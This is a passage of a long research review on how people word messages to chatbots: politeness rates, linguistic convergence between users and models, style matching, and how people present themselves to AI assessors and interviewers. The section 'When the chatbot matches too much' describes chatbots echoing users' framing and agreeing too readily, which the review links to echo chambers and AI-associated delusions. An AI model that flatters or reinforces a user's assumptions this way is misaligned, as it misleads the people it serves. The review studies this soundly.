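In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) counted politeness markers in 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked every label. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with a marker such as "please", a greeting or a thank-you fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025.

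Requests phrased like "Can you translate this?" fell from 8.5% to 5.2% of all requests, while sentence fragments such as "to English" rose from 4.3% to 9.0%. Text pasted in with no instruction rose from 3.9% to 7.6%. Direct orders also fell, from 34.1% to 28.0%, so users did not become more commanding. They more often left the chatbot to work out what they wanted. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of that fall came from more follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier messages, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

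This fits audience design, since users who believe a chatbot can infer what they leave out have less reason to be explicit. However, greater trust in the chatbot's understanding did not lead users to add the courtesies back, which suggests that people omit them because they seem pointless rather than because the chatbot might misread them.

The fall in politeness may reflect a change in who was using ChatGPT, rather than anyone becoming less polite. Many more people used it in 2025 than in 2023, and the newcomers may have been blunter from the start. People also choose which conversations to share. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge both problems.

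In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. A language model labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. Blunt and neutral are hard to tell apart because both definitions describe users who leave out the usual courtesies, so it is safer to say that about 6% of conversations were polite or deferential.

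There are reasons to be cautious about the 81.5% figure. The researchers adjusted their labelling instructions until the model's labels matched their own on ten sample conversations, a very small check for a quarter of a million. Each conversation also got only one label, so a single "thanks" in a long exchange may not have counted. The study also has no messages to people for comparison. Colleagues who message each other all day may be nearly as blunt, in which case the 81.5% would reflect how people write at work as much as their attitudes to machines.

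Counting polite words such as "please" can also miss politeness expressed in other ways. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from an assistant that a human secretly operated. It labelled sixteen participants "hyper-efficient", as they typed "next" and little else. Seven were polite and engaged, and six asked many questions but were only moderately polite. The remaining participant, who was polite enough to be put in a separate group, thanked and praised the assistant and even apologised to it, but never wrote "please".

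Mitiaeva and Xiao used a broader measure, which combined hedges, apologies, thanks, "please" and indirect requests. Relative to message length, ChatGPT's users softened their language slightly more than ChatGPT did. Mitiaeva and Xiao take this to mean that humans "remain socially careful" with a machine, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small difference. By one measure of effect size, the two human speakers in Topical-Chat differed from each other more than ChatGPT and its users did.

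Politeness also changes within a conversation. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people complete a series of text-based tasks with a chatbot. Participants' politeness fell as they went on, rose briefly at the start of a second task, and then fell again. It fell faster than in a separate, existing set of conversations between people, though the tasks may account for some of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people who used AI daily were slightly more polite than the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that people become less polite as they get used to chatbots, and it makes it more plausible that a changing mix of users explains the fall in politeness in shared ChatGPT prompts.

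People can be less polite to chatbots without treating them less socially. Karnam and colleagues found that users seemed to treat ChatGPT as humanlike in 22.5% of their messages, and that more users came to use it as a companion over time. People say "please" less to close friends than to strangers, so a drop in politeness could come from familiarity as well as indifference.

### What people say about their manners

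Users appear much politer in surveys than in the logs. According to KnowTechie, a 2025 YouGov survey of over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries found that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that another survey, by the publisher Future, found that 67% of users in the United States and 71% in Britain were polite.

Some of the gap arises because the surveys count people, while the logs count messages or conversations. If 43% of users are polite in one conversation out of seven and everyone else never is, about 6% of conversations will be polite, the share Shao and colleagues found. Those users might honestly describe themselves as regularly polite. People may also exaggerate their politeness in surveys. Rudeness shows a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, the software company Tidio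 found that most people have sworn at a chatbot at least once, and that users are often both polite and rude in the same conversation. Most users could have sworn at a chatbot at some point even if fewer than 1% of conversations are rude.

National averages are also hard to interpret. Americans, Danes and Swedes were the least polite to AI in the YouGov survey, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. But Elsweiler and colleagues cite research showing that "please" is routine in British requests and that Americans often avoid it. Answers to a question about "please" may therefore reflect how people in a country talk to each other rather than how they feel about machines.

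When surveys ask polite users for their reasons, most describe a habit. Mein-MMO's *70% of users say 'Hello' and 'Please' to ChatGPT* reports that in Future's December 2024 survey, 82% of polite Americans and 83% of polite Britons said it was simply normal to be polite to a human or an AI. The other 18% were polite out of fear that AI might one day hold bad manners against them, according to EnterpriseAM. Some of them were probably joking, but Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found that 39% of 2,000 Americans think people's past behaviour towards AI will one day be taken into account.

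Others are polite because they expect better answers. In Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*, an adviser on AI use argues that the most effective users have noticed that tone affects a chatbot's answers. People who leave out "please" and "thank you" mostly want to save time, according to the Future survey. Habit fits the view that people apply social rules to machines without much thought, while saving time fits audience design. Both probably play a part, often in the same person, but survey answers can't settle which account is right because people are not always good at explaining their own habits.

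## Who adapts to whom during a conversation

Blevins studied what happens after the chatbot replies, using up to 5,000 WildChat conversations with ChatGPT in each of eight languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Blevins calculated convergence scores for nine categories of function word and for the 100 most frequent nouns. The score measures how much more likely than usual a writer is to use a type of word just after their partner has used it. The English nouns all had at least one synonym, so writers could have used a different word instead of repeating their partner's.

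The table gives the English results. Its third column averages the eight categories other than negation.

| Who adapts to whom | All function words | Without negation | Negation only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.041 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, Ubuntu support | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.022 to 0.023 | 0.011 to 0.012 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

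Blevins concludes that people accommodate ChatGPT no differently than they would another person. The DailyDialog figures fit that conclusion, but English learners wrote those dialogues, so they are not spontaneous conversation. The Ubuntu chats are the better comparison, and ChatGPT's users scored over one and a half times as high as the people in those chats. Message length might explain the difference, since long messages can inflate matching and messages in the ChatGPT sample were about ten times as long on average, counting both sides. The results are good evidence that people still respond to their partner's wording when the partner is a machine, but weaker evidence that they do so to the same degree.

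Negation is unusual among the categories because users echoed ChatGPT's negations, while the people in both human collections barely echoed each other's. Blevins suggests that ChatGPT's own heavy matching may cause this. For example, a user writes that some code doesn't work, the chatbot apologises that it didn't work, and the user replies that it still doesn't. The user's second negation follows the chatbot's but would probably have appeared anyway. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee's method of skipping a turn would help to distinguish echoes from negations that users would have written anyway, but Blevins doesn't report using it.

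ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as much as they matched ChatGPT's. Much of ChatGPT's matching also came from negation. Without it, ChatGPT's score falls to 0.050, not far above the 0.041 for the speakers in DailyDialog. ChatGPT was also, on average, 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use one of the common nouns when the user had just used it.

As with function words, the formula may account for part of the gap in noun scores. If ChatGPT used each noun in three times as many messages as its users did because its replies were longer, the same overlap would produce a score three times as high, which is roughly the gap in the table.

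ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages, by between 95% and 213% for function words. Comparing the languages with each other is harder. For example, Italian had the highest scores for both ChatGPT and its users, but its dictionary covered only five of the nine categories. The conversations between humans were all in English, so the study can't show whether Turkish or Chinese speakers adapt to ChatGPT as they adapt to each other.

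Blevins also tested whether matching rose or fell from turn to turn, separately for each language, for users and ChatGPT, and for each type of word. Of these 32 trends, ten were statistically significant, four upwards and six downwards. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some are probably real, but they have no common direction. For example, users and ChatGPT matched each other's function words more as the conversation went on in Russian, but less in Portuguese.

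### Slow drift on the user's side

*Who Accommodates Whom?*, by Chen, Guan and Jeong, did find that users adapted more as a conversation went on, though still less than the chatbot, which adapted at once. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, the paper compared each message's function words with those of the writer's own partner and those of a random partner. GPT-4o's first reply was closer to its own user than to a random one by 0.171. Over the next ten turns, this gap averaged 0.068 and stayed level. Users were closer to their own chatbot than to a random one by 0.037 on average, and their gap grew by about 0.004 a turn. If the growth were linear, the gap would rise from about 0.02 to 0.054 over the ten turns. These figures are differences in similarity, so their resemblance to Blevins's scores is a coincidence.

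This measure treats the user and the chatbot the same way, so the chatbot's larger gap cannot come from the arithmetic that may inflate Blevins's noun scores. The gap could still partly reflect topic, because a chatbot nearly always answers the user's message, while the user can ignore the reply and ask about something else.

Users' drift was small and uneven. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations. The growth was statistically significant only for "I" and "you" words, and it was concentrated in the 626 conversations whose first message contained none of the keywords the researchers used to identify topics. Similarity did not grow in conversations about coding or factual questions. When the researchers dropped the first of the ten turns, the estimated growth halved and was no longer significant, though the smaller sample also made any growth harder to detect.

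Chen, Guan and Jeong think users may be adopting GPT-4o's habit of saying "I" rarely and "you" moderately often, and perhaps presenting themselves differently as a result. But people in the Switchboard telephone calls also said "I" less as they went on, so the decline is not unique to conversations with chatbots. And if users were drifting towards GPT-4o's general style, they would also become more like randomly chosen GPT-4o messages, and the gap would not grow. The growing gap suggests something particular to each conversation. This could be role-play, which the researchers list among the conversations without keywords. When a user and a chatbot both start writing lines for characters who say "I" and "you", the role-play itself makes their pronouns more alike.

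A user can respond to a chatbot's style at a constant rate and still grow more similar to it. Suppose "you" makes up 5% of a chatbot's words and 1% of a user's, and on each turn the user moves a tenth of the remaining distance. The user reaches 1.4% after one turn and about 3.5% after nine, so a measure of similarity would rise while a measure of responsiveness stayed flat. Blevins makes the same point in reply to Chen, Guan and Jeong. But the adjustments add up only if they last. A user who echoes a word and then returns to her usual style is just as responsive but ends up no closer to the chatbot. It is also unclear why adjustments would accumulate only for pronouns, since Blevins's users responded to articles, prepositions and conjunctions as well.

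The contrast with human conversation is weaker still. In Switchboard, callers seemed to become less like their own partners relative to random ones, but the p-value of 0.055 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A simpler test, which left out the comparison with random partners, found that similarity fell within each call (p = 0.022). Even if the decline is real, it may have more to do with talking on the telephone than with talking to a human. While one caller tells a story, the other says "uh-huh", which contains no function words to match. Callers' function words were less similar to their partner's than to a random stranger's. Blevins's written conversations between humans are a better guide, and function-word matching neither rose nor fell in them.

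### The same subject in different styles

A chatbot can respond strongly to its user without closely matching their style. In *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) calculated overall style matching for about 29,000 English WildChat conversations in which every message had at least twenty words. The average score was about 0.68, below the usual ranges in LIWC's guidance for both conversations (0.83 to 0.94) and texts that are not conversations (0.75 to 0.88).

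Users and ChatGPT were therefore less alike than two ordinary pieces of prose. This is consistent with Blevins, because ChatGPT can become much more likely to write "not" after a user does while still using many articles and prepositions that a terse request leaves out. The chatbot is also not the only reason for the low score. When Durandard and colleagues had other models continue passages from 571 novels, the scores were around 0.80, probably in part because a page of a novel gives a model more ordinary prose to match than a request mixed with code does. Larger models matched no better than smaller ones, and in the novel task they tended to match a little less.

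Matching in WildChat fell between the first exchange and the second, then stayed level. Chen, Guan and Jeong similarly found that GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply. Both results may be partly because an opening message often sets out a whole request, while a follow-up may be as short as "make it shorter".

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) found a similar split between subject and style in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides' meaning converged in about 77% of conversations, while their style diverged in about 57%. The AI did more of the adapting. Convergence in meaning is unsurprising, because both sides are writing about the same task. The style result is more informative, but 57% is not far from an even split, and it doesn't show how far apart the styles moved. Convergence also varied with the language and location of the conversation, and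 with users' sentence length, emoji and tentative wording. The study calls these "AI-divide patterns", but they would disadvantage users only if those whose chatbot matched them less also got less out of it.

### Starting lower and responding normally

A convergence score measures how far a writer moves from their own usual level in response to their partner's wording. People can therefore write more curtly to chatbots, as Zhang and Yu's customers did, and still adapt to a chatbot's wording as much as to a person's. Suppose a woman uses an article in 80% of her messages to people and 50% of her messages to a chatbot. In both settings, the figure rises by three percentage points when her partner has just used one. Her convergence score is 0.03 with both, although she leaves out articles far more often with the chatbot.

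The two changes have opposite effects. Chatbots usually write in full, polite sentences, so a user who drops courtesies and grammar starts further from the chatbot's style than if she wrote as she does to people. Convergence then moves her slightly closer to it. This may be one reason why overall similarity is so low in WildChat.

This reconciliation is incomplete because the studies measured different things. Zhang and Yu had a model rate politeness and grammar, while Blevins counted function words and nouns. A user could echo a chatbot's pronouns normally without ever saying "please" back. Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness fell during conversations with a chatbot, which suggests that politeness, at least, does not simply follow the chatbot's example.

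An earlier paper by Bhatt and Rios (2021), *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*, found that people accommodated bots differently from how they accommodated other humans, which contrasts with Blevins's conclusion. Blevins reports that Bhatt and Rios attributed this difference to their systems' often incoherent replies, which disrupted the conversation. This fits Blevins's suggestion that people fall into their usual habits of accommodation once a model writes coherently enough.

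A fluency threshold is plausible, though Blevins did not test for one by varying fluency. If one exists, further improvements in fluency should make little difference once a model has passed it. Chen, Guan and Jeong's results fit this, since users were closer to their own chatbot by 0.034 with GPT-3.5 and by 0.036 with GPT-4o. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that topic produces most of the similarity and fluency has little effect.

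Results from a word game give some reason to doubt that people treat fluent models exactly as they treat other people. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play with human partners and with GPT-4o. In each round, both players wrote a word at the same time, trying to match each other without reusing any earlier word. Successful games took longer with GPT-4o, averaging 8.4 rounds across conditions, compared with 6.4 between humans. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o.

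Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed GPT-4o adapting to them more than a human would, so they did not adapt in return. If the same thing happens in ordinary chats, it could be one reason users adapt less than chatbots do. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have had unusual word associations that were hard for players to guess.

The researchers sometimes told players that their human partner was an AI, or that their AI partner was human. The label made no detectable difference, unlike in Shechtman and Horowitz's desert-survival experiment, where belief alone changed how much people wrote. There were few players, so an effect could have gone unnoticed. But the two results are compatible if people decide how much effort and courtesy to offer based on what they think their partner is, and choose particular words in response to what the partner does.

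### Users' national cultures

*Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) examines which social groups adapt most. WildChat cannot show this, so the study uses PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 participants from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The participants also gave their age, gender and country of birth. The study sorts the countries into four groups on each of six scales devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and "power distance" (how readily a society accepts hierarchy).

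Chang and Wang tested whether one side's use of a word category helped predict its use in the other side's next message, beyond what the other side's own previous message predicted. They tested over 100 categories. In every cultural group they compared, models adapted to users in more categories (47% to 81% of categories) than users adapted to models (18% to 46%).

Some groups of users seemed to adapt much more than others. On the "indulgence" scale, which reflects how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves, users from the highest-scoring countries adapted in 46% of categories and users from the lowest-scoring in 19%. Users from the least hierarchical countries adapted in 31% of categories, compared with 25% for those from the most hierarchical, but this difference might well disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Users from individualist countries did not differ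 significantly from other users in how much they adapted, although models adapted somewhat more to them.

These percentages count statistically significant results, which become more common with more data. A group with more conversations could therefore appear more adaptable even if its members adapted no more than others. Country scores are also averages, so they may not describe a particular participant well. PRISM does not include messages from the same participants to other people, so it cannot show whether a group that adapts a lot to chatbots also adapts a lot to everyone else.

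Chang and Wang also report that users and models converged over time in 58 of the 98 categories with significant results. But they counted a category as converging if its similarity grew more than the average, so some categories would count even if similarity fell in all of them. This result is poor evidence that conversations become more alike, and it does not settle the disagreement between Blevins and Chen, Guan and Jeong.

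### When the chatbot matches too much

Blevins and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether models match their partner's language more than people do. They had sixteen versions of Gemma and Llama continue existing dialogues from three collections, which gave 48 combinations of model and collection. In 79% of these, the model reused significantly more of the previous message's words than the original speaker had, and in 62.5% it matched the message's length more closely. The model matched function words more closely in 10% to 56% of combinations, depending on the category of word.

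Half of these models were trained only to continue text. The other half also received instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and they generally matched less. Training a model to be helpful may encourage it to add new information instead of repeating what it has read. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated from the previous message more than people did.

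It is less clear that chatbots over-match grammar. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that models' sentence structures overlapped with the previous message more than people's did, but that models were no more likely than people to reuse a structure because their partner had just used it. A reply can overlap more just by containing more kinds of sentence. The best evidence of over-matching in chatbots therefore concerns nouns and names, which carry much of a message's framing.

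Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to help "a diversity hire who is struggling". The phrase implies that the employee got the job because of their identity. If the chatbot replies with five paragraphs on supporting diversity hires, it builds on that assumption. The manager then reads the phrase in polished prose that seems to come from a knowledgeable third party. Because people also echo nouns, the manager becomes slightly more likely to use the phrase in the next message, and the chatbot to repeat it again. This can strengthen the framing even if the model would never have introduced it. If a colleague asked about "a new employee who is struggling" instead, that wording would be the one repeated.

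None of the studies described here showed that this happens with prejudiced language. The nouns Blevins counted were common ones such as "time", "code" and "company". Repeating a word is also different from endorsing it. A good reply might repeat "diversity hire" to question it, and ChatGPT's frequent negations after a user's negation could include disagreement as well as agreement.

Matching becomes more worrying when the model also agrees too readily. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) describes research on chatbots that remember past conversations or store user profiles, and warns that people who let a model do their thinking over a long period could end up in an echo chamber. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) treats a model's alignment with its user's language as one possible mechanism in a more extreme case, delusions associated with AI use. For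 everyday prejudice, the risk is milder but harder to notice, since each user sees only the answers to their own wording. Tests that use neutrally worded questions would miss it too, because the bias would enter with the user's first message.

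## Experiments on how people write and present themselves to a machine

Zhang and Yu could not rule out from their logs that politer customers were more likely to reach a human. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning either the partner each person gets or what each person is told about the partner. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in manners, typing habits and the difficulty of their problems, so a reliable difference in what they write comes from whatever the experimenters varied.

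A researcher who replaces a human agent with a chatbot also changes how fast the answers come, how long they are and what mistakes they contain. Any of these could affect what the customer types next. Researchers can isolate the effect of people's beliefs about their conversation partner by keeping the partner the same and changing only those beliefs. Changing only a chatbot's tone shows whether users adopt that tone, but not whether they would have written differently to a human.

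### Telling customers that a human may read along

*More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2019 experiment in which a telecommunications company let researchers vary how much customers learned about the employees who helped its chatbot, Lisa, reply. Lisa's greeting made clear that it was an automated chatbot. The software, which predated LLM chatbots, matched each message to a purpose, such as cancelling a contract. When its confidence in the match was 95% or lower, an employee approved, edited or wrote the reply. The company had never told customers that employees were involved.

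For two weeks the company assigned 8,966 customers at random to four versions of the chat. The first never mentioned the employees. In the second, the greeting added that if Lisa did not know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". In the third, customers learned of the colleague only when an employee stepped in. The fourth used both notices.

| When customers learned of the human colleague | Words per customer message | Share of function words | Employee messages per chat |
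|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.12 | 35.0% | 0.74 |
| In the greeting | 8.75 | 39.9% | 1.03 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.21 | 35.7% | 1.02 |
| Both | 8.90 | 39.4% | 1.26 |

The sentence in the greeting led customers to write 23% more words per message. The share of function words also rose, which suggests that more of them were writing sentences instead of keywords. Everyone knew that Lisa was a chatbot, so the mere possibility of a human reader made the difference, as Bell's audience design predicts for third parties who may be listening in. The increase is close to the 25% in Shechtman and Horowitz's desert-survival experiment, where students believed that their partner was human. But the difference between the groups was only about 0.3 standard deviations, so many customers who knew about the employees still wrote less than many who did not.

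The new greeting also implied that Lisa might fail, so customers might have written more just to be understood. Gnewuch and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 410 people, some of whom saw the neutral phrase "If the situation requires" instead. The wording made no detectable difference. In their other online experiment, they traced the longer messages to a concern with making a good impression.

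Announcing the colleague later had little effect on how customers wrote. The averages understate any effect, because they include messages written before the announcement, and because 38.5% of the customers assigned to receive it never did, since no employee had to step in.

Gnewuch and colleagues also argue that the longer, more natural messages created extra work for employees because the software was worse at handling them. The table gives some reason to doubt that this was the main cause of the extra work, since the later announcement added almost as many employee messages per chat as the greeting did but barely changed how customers wrote. Perhaps customers keep talking when they know an employee is there. Customers who learned about the employees at the start were also more likely to ask for one, although only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request.

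If the software did handle keywords better, people who had learned to type them had an advantage. Someone who wrote to Lisa as they would to a shop assistant was more likely to have to wait for an employee. LLM chatbots handle full sentences easily, so this disadvantage has probably gone, but people may well still want to impress a human reader.

### Changing the chatbot's tone

In *Mind the Style*, the embassy experiment described earlier, 312 people got help from either a friendly or a direct chatbot. Simpler measures than the style embeddings also showed no convergence. The friendly chatbot wrote more words per turn and used more positive words than the direct one, but its users did neither, and they sent about as many messages as users of the direct chatbot. Gender and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference to the number of messages or their length.

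People still responded to the tone in other ways. Users of the friendly chatbot rated the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct chatbot. But warmth may not explain the difference in success. The direct chatbot gave out some clues only when users asked for them, and its instructions forbade it to suggest follow-up questions. The friendly chatbot had no such ban, so it may also have been more helpful. People who just followed written directions did best.

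Participants in *Mind the Style* had little room to copy a tone, because a question such as "Which church?" is hard to make warmer or colder and the exchange lasted eight minutes at most. They were also told that finding the embassy usually took six to eight turns, which may have evened out the number of messages.

In the word counts described earlier, the chatbot's language was linked to the user's in some categories, including numbers and work-related words. The route itself could explain some of these links, since anyone discussing a walk of four blocks will mention numbers. More categories were linked in the direct condition (13 of 37) than in the friendly one (7 of 37). Accommodation theory would predict the opposite if people converge on partners they like. Counting significant results is a crude way to compare two groups, but the counts give no sign that friendliness drew people closer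 to the chatbot's style.

### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

People applying for a job or a university place have a stronger reason to think about how they come across. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people in total. Those who thought an AI would assess them stressed their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion.

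In one of the studies, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. They were randomly assigned to have either an AI or a person judge how they approached an unspecified task. They then rated their agreement with statements about themselves from 1 to 7. Those expecting an AI agreed more with analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00 on average, against 5.59 for those expecting a person) and less with intuitive ones such as "I would go by what felt good to me" (4.20 against 4.82).

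Goergen and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI assessment puts analytical qualities before intuitive ones. Asked whether their assessor would do this, participants gave the AI 5.79 out of 7 and the human 4.19. The belief may be wrong, because an employer could also use AI to look for warmth. People may adapt even when no AI is assessing them. A hiring company surveyed 1,421 applicants who had completed its game-based assessment. The more they suspected that an algorithm was judging them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, although the correlation was weak (0.12). According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse is a professor, the company's software does not use AI.

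The researchers used a ranking task to test whether the belief causes the change. Participants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical qualities add up to 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and to less if the analytical ones rank higher. The ranking had a small real consequence, since it decided who could join a pool of research participants. In the first study to use the task, the median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference that moving one analytical quality up two places could produce.

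In a later study with 2,321 people, the median score was 18 among those expecting an algorithm to assess them and 20 among those expecting a person. A third group also expected an algorithm, but first had to write down why their idea of what it was good at might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as with a human assessor. Another study had people write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical (median 21) than people expecting a human (median 20).

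This is good evidence that the effect depends on people's beliefs about algorithms and not on a fixed reaction to machines. The second exercise is less convincing because explaining why an algorithm might give weight to emotion almost tells people what to emphasise. The first, milder exercise only partly weakened the belief that algorithms favour analysis in a pretest, yet it removed the whole effect in the main study, so it may also have made people less inclined to guess what the assessor wanted.

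### Who gets selected

The most quoted figure from this research is that 27% of participants would be selected for a job only if an AI assessed them. It comes from a simulation based on a study in which 1,138 people described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. At the first stage, people who faced no assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, those expecting a human assessor 5.60, and those expecting an AI 5.85. People therefore presented themselves as more analytical for a human too, but the increase was more than twice as large for an AI.

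The researchers then imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. However, answers to such questions vary from day to day, so some people would pass on one occasion and fail on another even with the same assessor. One would need to subtract that variation to know how much of the 27% is due to AI.

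Many employers also have a fixed number of places. If all applicants raised their analytical scores by the same amount, the same people would still rank highest. The choice changes when some applicants adjust more than others, so an AI assessor could disadvantage a social group even if it treats everyone's answers the same way. Applicants who share the common belief about AI and act on it would gain over those who describe themselves as usual, but they would lose out if the job needs intuition.

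Goergen and colleagues looked for such differences in a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Younger people adjusted more, and the effect was statistically detectable only below about age 62. Attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and everyday use made no significant difference. Age was the only one of many characteristics with a significant result (p = 0.03), so the finding could be a fluke. It is worth testing again because, if it holds, AI assessment would change the relative standing of older and younger applicants.

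Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a study with over 2,300 people, the median in the ranking task was 18 when an AI assessed them, 20 when a human did, and 19 when an AI made the early assessments and a human decided. Lisa's customers also changed how they wrote because a human might read their messages. In both cases, people seem to have written or ranked for both a machine and a human.

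These experiments concern assessment, and most involved no conversation. Participants filled in rating scales or ranked qualities, so the results show which qualities people choose to display, not how their wording changes. In the most realistic study, 278 freelancers applied for a job on Upwork and rated themselves from intuitive (1) to analytical (7). The average was 4.41 when the advertisement said that an AI would assess them and 4.02 when it said a human would, though the researchers could not guarantee that the freelancers were divided at random.

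### AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews, so the experiment varied who asked the questions, whereas Goergen and colleagues varied who did the assessing.

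In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by humans. For example, if 10% of applicants interviewed by humans received offers, 11.2% of those interviewed by the AI would. More of the applicants interviewed by the AI also started the job and stayed in it, and they were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, and gathered more information relevant to hiring.

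In an article from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, Jabarian says that AI "changes how information is expressed in the interview". This could mean that applicants talk differently to a machine, or just that a more consistent interviewer gives them a better chance to say what matters. The results so far favour the second explanation, since the transcripts show that the AI conducted interviews differently. Testing the first would require human and AI interviewers to ask the same questions in the same order.

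Jabarian also says that applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by a person. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it measures only what applicants perceived, and some people may be slower to suspect a machine of sexism. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the result concerns the interview, not who got the job.

In a much smaller study, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 15 students talk to a voice chatbot about their use of AI tools and then discuss the experience with a researcher. Five of them said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. One who spoke English as a second language liked that the chatbot never got confused, and said that a language barrier often leads to misunderstandings with human listeners. A chatbot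 that doesn't get confused could therefore spare some speakers from adapting their language in ways that others never have to.

Some participants also put less effort into their answers. One said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Zhang and colleagues suggest that people feel less pressure to hide things when no human is listening, but also less obligation to explain them.

The chatbot's interviewing technique could explain part of this. Only 4.9% of its 428 turns asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said. In 28.7% of the turns with a question, it asked several at once, despite an instruction not to, and students often answered only the first. A human who interviewed this way would get thin answers too. Students' answers were about the same length in both parts of the session, with medians of 18.4 and 18.6 words, but the parts covered different topics,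 so this is not a proper comparison. The study had 15 participants, no random assignment and no human interviewer for the main questions, so it can suggest explanations but cannot test them well.

### Whether people are more candid about prejudice

People often answer interviewers in ways that make themselves look good, a tendency known as social desirability bias. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, where a human interviewer may trigger this bias.

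The same reasoning applies to prejudice, though *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* does not name it among its examples. A man who tells a human interviewer that he would welcome neighbours of any ethnicity might admit to an AI that he would not. This fits the evidence from Lisa's customers, who seemed to care more about their image once they knew a human might read along.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people express prejudiced views more frankly to a machine, and there are reasons to doubt that they always would. One of the students interviewed by the chatbot worried that it might be monitoring everything. Lisa's customers wrote, if anything, slightly more negatively when they knew from the start about the human colleague. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to vent their frustration to someone who can feel it, or that they may find a chatbot more annoying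 when a human is available.

A good test would randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer and ask everyone the same questions about other social groups in the same order. If the AI still received a higher rate of prejudiced answers, people might be admitting what they hide from humans, or they might be provoking the machine to see what it does, as many of Cleverbot's users probably did. Comparing the answers with how the same people behave elsewhere would help show which explanation is right.

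Whether people speak or type may also matter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some could talk about anything, while others received a daily topic that was either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal. On average, text users spent 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, neutral-voice users 5.56 minutes and expressive-voice users 6.16 minutes.

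The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, so they are only indirect evidence about candour. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups ended up less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, though less dependent on the chatbot. These effects are tiny, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. The voices also came with different instructions about what to say, so the three versions of the chatbot differed in more than how people talked to them. A study of whether people open up more to an AI than to a human should at least use speech for both or text for both, since a spoken interview with a human and a typed one with a chatbot differ in more than the interviewer.

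### Why some labels change nothing

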